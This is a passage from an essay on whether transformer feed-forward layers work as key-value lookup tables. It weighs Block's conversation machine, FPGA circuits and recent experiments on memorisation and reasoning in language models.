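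Kitcher rejected patterns that can accommodate any fact, such as the argument that something happened because God wanted it to. The algebra of editing differs because it permits only one answer to how far a particular edit spreads. The key-value form comes closer to Kitcher's example if someone uses it to explain why a model recalls the capital of France, but would have used it equally to explain why a model adds two numbers.

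James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives another account, in which a good explanation shows how the result would have changed if something else had been different. The key-value form can do this for a hidden unit, since switching off unit i would remove aᵢvᵢ from the layer's output. It can't explain why one layer looks up parity and another counts, because both layers have the form, so the explanation has to come from their particular weights.

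A notation can also be valuable for the research it leads to. The similarity between feed-forward layers and attention led Sukhbaatar and colleagues to merge the two, and Garcia and colleagues used Kohonen's sum to build a layer that stores facts without training. These are good reasons to keep using the notation, but they aren't evidence that ordinary training produces separate entries for facts.

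It also helps to compare the key-value form with other universal descriptions. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022), Caglar Aytekin showed that one can write any neural network exactly as a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of yes-or-no questions. For a ReLU layer, the questions are whether each hidden unit is active. Once we know the answers, the layer's output is a simple linear function of its input. The two-bit parity counter, with s as the sum of its inputs, becomes this tree:

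- Is s greater than 0? If not, return 0.
- If so, is s greater than 1? If not, return s.
- If so, return s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s.

For the input (1, 1), s is 2 and the tree correctly returns 0. A layer with m hidden units can have up to 2ᵐ combinations of answers, so the tree for a large layer would be far too big to write down, though it would still describe the layer exactly. The word "memory" suggests that a layer recalls things, while "decision tree" suggests that it follows rules. Since both descriptions fit the same layer, neither suggestion follows from the mathematics.

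### From notation to hypothesis

The key-value form can explain how a model answers a question only if we add a claim that could be false, such as that each fact in a certain set depends on at most five hidden units. To test that claim, a researcher could use some wordings of a fact to identify its units, then switch them off and test other wordings. If the claim is true, the model should lose that fact and keep the rest. The same procedure should not appear to succeed on a network with random weights.

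This hypothesis could fail if the units matter only for the original wordings, or if they also affect many other facts. The results for BERT's "knowledge neurons" already count against a strong version of the hypothesis. A weaker version, in which a few units contribute to a fact that many other units also support, would need to specify how large that contribution should be.

The claim that a layer calculates needs the same kind of test. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions into addition problems. This was such a test because the model could have answered with a month instead of a sum.

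## What follows about lookup and thought

Many philosophers think intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers, so it matters whether a model looks them up or works them out. The best-known argument for this view describes a machine that converses perfectly by lookup alone.

### A machine with every reply in store

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a list of every exchange of typed sentences that fits into an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the list is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out those in which one party always replies sensibly and records them on tape. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types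 the fourth sentence of one of them.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares it to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games would be brilliant, but they wouldn't be evidence that the person copying the moves is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

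Block allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, even though people built it. The conversation machine lacks a "richness" of processing that Block admits he cannot define. Showing that a system is unlike this machine therefore removes one reason to deny that it is intelligent, but does not prove that it is.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, rejects his argument on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. By that standard, Block's machine would not be intelligent. Block replies that anyone who adds this requirement to a definition of intelligence has already accepted that inner processing matters.

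The machine would also be too large to build. On Block's rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. That is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but a real language model could not be one. A model with ten trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is too few to store even one bit per conversation.

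So no language model is literally Block's machine. A model could still store a much smaller set of answers from its training data and adapt them to new questions. Block suggested something similar for a machine that only had to converse as well as most people. It would combine a fairly small store of conversations with a "bag of tricks".

### An argument with two meanings

The key-value form makes it tempting to apply Block's verdict to transformers:

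1. Feed-forward layers are key-value memories.
2. Key-value memories look up stored answers.
3. Transformers consist largely of feed-forward layers, so they look up their answers.
4. A system that only looks up its answers does not think.
5. Therefore, transformers do not think.

The first two steps are both plausible only because "key-value memory" changes meaning between them. If the term refers only to the formula, step 1 is true of every feed-forward layer, but step 2 is false, because the layer that finds parity by counting also has this form.

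If a key-value memory is instead a store of learned items that the layer retrieves depending on the input, step 2 is true by definition. But step 1 then becomes a claim about particular trained layers, which researchers would have to establish layer by layer. The evidence so far is mixed. The hidden unit that responds to "owing in large" and favours "part" resembles an entry in a table, but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers.

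A well-known criticism of language models has a similar ambiguity. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) distinguishes two readings of this description. It could mean only that models combine words according to how often they occur together, which describes the task but not how a model performs it. It could also mean that models draw at random from a learned lookup table, which is a claim about the method and could be false.

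Showing that the key-value form is only notation also would not show that transformers think rather than look things up. A layer can have this form and really be a table, as the parity table is.

Block also describes a version of his machine with a single fixed reply at each point in a conversation, and one could build it as a two-layer perceptron. We can write the conversation so far as a string of bits and give every possible string its own hidden unit, using the same keys and biases as in the parity table. Each unit's value encodes the recorded reply to its string. This perceptron would have the same form as every feed-forward layer, but it would have no intelligence.

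The first argument is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the "Redescription Fallacy", which is arguing that a system can't have some ability merely because its workings can be described in simpler terms, such as next-token prediction or linear algebra. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers that strike strings, and it can still produce harmony. The conclusion would follow only with evidence that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the ability. Such evidence is hard to find for the key-value form, since a wide enough layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

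In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024), the same philosophers add that writing a whole language model as a single mathematical function would not explain what it does. They think an explanation has to identify the parts that cause the behaviour, which requires changing those parts and observing the effects. A key-value description also gives no reason to treat people and machines differently. Gershman and colleagues described models of human memory in key-value form, and nobody would conclude from this that people do not think.

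### Circuits made of tables

Step 3 is also flawed because even if every feed-forward layer were a lookup table, the whole transformer would not necessarily be a table of answers.

A common type of computer chip, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), is a counterexample. It contains thousands to millions of lookup tables, each of which typically takes four to six bits as input and returns one bit. Engineers fill in the tables and set the connections between them after buying the chip, so the same chip can become a video decoder or a processor that runs ordinary programs.

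To add two binary numbers, an FPGA needs only two small tables for each column of digits. Both tables receive one digit from each number and the carry from the previous column. One returns the digit of the sum, and the other returns the carry for the next column:

| Ones among the three inputs | Digit of the sum | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

In binary, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01. The right-hand column contains two ones, so its digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The next column contains a 1, a 0 and the carry, which again gives 0 and a carry of 1. The result is 100, which is binary for 4.

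A circuit can add two 32-bit numbers using 64 lookup tables, each with eight entries, one for every combination of three bits. That is 512 entries in all. A single table covering every pair of 32-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Every step is a literal lookup, but no table contains the full sum, and the circuit can add numbers that nobody has added before.

Engineers could instead fill the tables with telephone numbers. The whole chip would then be a lookup table, just like its parts. Knowing that a system consists of tables is therefore not enough to tell whether it calculates, because that depends on what the tables contain and how they are connected.

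A transformer also connects its parts in sequence, much as the 2015 memory network chained two lookups to find Sam's apple. It adds each token it writes to its input, so the chain gets longer as the text grows. The comparison with a chip is otherwise loose, because feed-forward layers blend many values while a chip's table returns one entry, and training sets the layers' weights without anyone planning the circuit. The chip example shows that step 3 does not follow, but it does not establish what any transformer computes.

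### Lookup, representation and approximate retrieval

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King describe neural networks as lookup tables rewired by experience. In a passage Yetman quotes, they object that such tables "only give back what has been already put in". For example, a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

A single table with exact entries can return only answers that were put into it, but a soft memory can return a blend of its entries, and a circuit that adds can return sums that nobody stored. An answer that nobody put in is therefore evidence against a single exact table, but it does not rule out lookup altogether.

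Yetman argues that language models are more than lookup tables because they can handle inputs unlike those in their training data. One of Yetman's examples is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. It made legal moves 99.99% of the time. Its developers then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on games that included the missing lines.

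In the other example, researchers gave a GPT model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers in 34% of cases, compared with 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. They also rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model still scored 36%, although a memorised list of colour codes would not have helped.

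Yetman concludes that these models use representations. In Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information the system can use, and using it helps cause behaviour that still works when conditions change. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for a traveller, who can use it to plan routes that nobody has listed. Yetman grants that success on unfamiliar inputs is not conclusive proof of representation. The Othello result is stronger than the colour result, because the colour model was still wrong most of the time.

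A defender of lookup can reply that a language model is a "fuzzy hash table", which puts similar inputs into the same bucket and gives them similar outputs. Yetman's example is a machine that translates English into French by comparing pairs of letters. It has stored "kitten" with the translation *chaton*. The new word "kitty" shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the machine translates it as *chaton* too.

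Yetman answers that the buckets are learned representations of features of the input, so a fuzzy table is one way of using representations rather than an alternative to them. This is a good reply to anyone who says that language models have no representations. It is less effective against someone who says that the models retrieve answers instead of reasoning, because the translator does retrieve *chaton* from a store.

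Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, defends that second claim and describes language models as doing "universal approximate retrieval". A language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database returns exact records. Kambhampati thinks this explains both why models seem creative and why they make things up. This reconstruction also makes retrieval hard to tell from reasoning. The interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" may once have tested how well candidates reason, but now it mostly shows whether they have practised on lists of interview questions.

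Kambhampati's group tested models on Blocks World, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4, released in 2023, produced correct plans about 30% of the time. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the problems' structure, its performance collapsed. Such changes don't affect ordinary planning programs.

GPT-4 evidently relied on familiar words, as expected under approximate retrieval. But rotating the colours disguised familiar material in a similar way and made no difference. The same model may depend on familiar material in one task and generalise in another, so neither result justifies a conclusion about language models as a whole.

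It is also unclear what would count as evidence against approximate retrieval. Kambhampati writes that if further training on planning problems made a model better at them, it would only convert planning into retrieval from memory. But Gromov's networks also learned from examples, and their weights calculate sums on a 97-hour clock. If every learned ability counts as retrieval, the word applies to all trained networks, just as the key-value form applies to all two-layer perceptrons. The test with disguised names is more informative because a model could pass it, and passing would be evidence against approximate retrieval.

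Millière and Buckner take a position between these two, accepting that models sometimes reproduce their training data but arguing that they can also blend patterns from it flexibly enough to produce something new. Because the training data of large models may contain almost any test question, they give weight to artificial tasks in which researchers control what a network has seen. In one such task, networks learn to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then must carry out new combinations. Early networks did poorly on such tests, but later transformers reached good to perfect accuracy, often with changes to their design or training.

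Newer models often write a long intermediate text before they answer. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that this improves results. They describe the training behind it as compiling into the model's weights the signal from a verifier, a program that checks final answers. But they argue against reading the intermediate text as a record of thought.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using examples that included the steps of a search algorithm as well as the path it found. They then trained models on examples in which the steps came from a different maze. These models found paths as well as models trained on the correct steps, or better. The written steps can therefore help a model without being a logical route to its answer. This is a reason to distrust the steps as an explanation, but it isn't evidence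 that the model looked up the path, since it could calculate the path in its activations.

### Removing what recitation depends on

Another approach is to damage a model's weights and see which abilities survive. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They started by writing the weight matrices of its feed-forward layers as sums of simple terms:

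W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a direction in the matrix's input, each uᵢ is a direction in its output, and Cᵢⱼ is a number. The terms are outer products, like the ones in Kohonen's memory. One can write any matrix this way, so the sum by itself gives no information about what the model has memorised.

The informative step was ranking the terms by curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights change in a given direction. Merullo and colleagues estimated each term's curvature by multiplying how strongly typical text activates vⱼ by how sensitive the error is to changes along uᵢ. A term that many texts rely on has high average curvature. A term that matters only for one memorised passage may affect that passage sharply, but it contributes little to the average over millions of tokens. They therefore expected the terms with low average curvature to support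 recitation.

They removed low-curvature terms from three of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature in the two matrices that read each layer's input. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of them. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used in designing the edit, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general damage. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

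| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

An edit that removed most recitation did not ruin the model's reasoning, which suggests that the model did not produce all its answers by reciting stored text. On factual questions, the model remained good at finding an answer in a text it was given but became worse at recalling one from its weights.

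The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that the model memorised its sums, but they also suggest that precise calculation may depend on directions in the weights that few other tasks use. The few hidden units that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition are an example of such specialisation. A small part of the model that performs calculations could therefore have low average curvature, just like a part that stores a rare passage.

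Even among facts, accuracy hardly changed for common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% of its original level for companies and their chief executives. The curvature measure therefore seems to reflect how widely the model uses some of its weights, which is different from whether it looks up an answer.

The experiment shows that recitation and logical reasoning depend on the weights of these layers to very different extents. The key-value form could not have revealed this difference. But the edit doesn't cleanly separate the model's memory from its reasoning. The researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, and they warn that the memorised text might resurface after further training.

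### Stored numbers and unsolved problems

More recent models also retrieve some answers. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) asked 22 leading models to predict properties of molecules from 12 datasets. A good chemist can estimate how well a compound dissolves in water without having seen the measurement, but nobody can work out the third digit of a published result from the molecule's structure, because that digit usually lies within the measurement error.

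Busch and colleagues therefore examined the digits of each answer. When a model had the first digit right, they checked how often it also had the second and third right. They compared this with the best result someone could achieve by knowing how the numbers in the dataset are distributed but nothing about the molecule. The models did significantly better in 89 of the 264 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, a model's median error was 0.020 kilocalories per mole, although most measurements had an assumed uncertainty of 0.6.

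With the models set to reason as little as possible, the number of such combinations fell from 89 to 47, so more reasoning went together with more retrieval. A model might use its intermediate text to help it recall a number, and evidence that it reasons therefore doesn't show that it has stopped looking things up. Because the test concerns whole models, it also doesn't show which layers contain the numbers or whether each number has its own entry.

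If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved when its training ended, it can't have found the solution in a table of training answers, because there was no solution to store. Merullo and colleagues refer to a "growing trophy case" of achievements on new tasks near the limits of human ability, and they consider it a strong argument against explaining everything that models do as memorisation.

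Such a solution is still weak evidence about any single layer. A model produces it over many tokens, each passing through every layer, and some layers may retrieve known theorems or familiar phrases.
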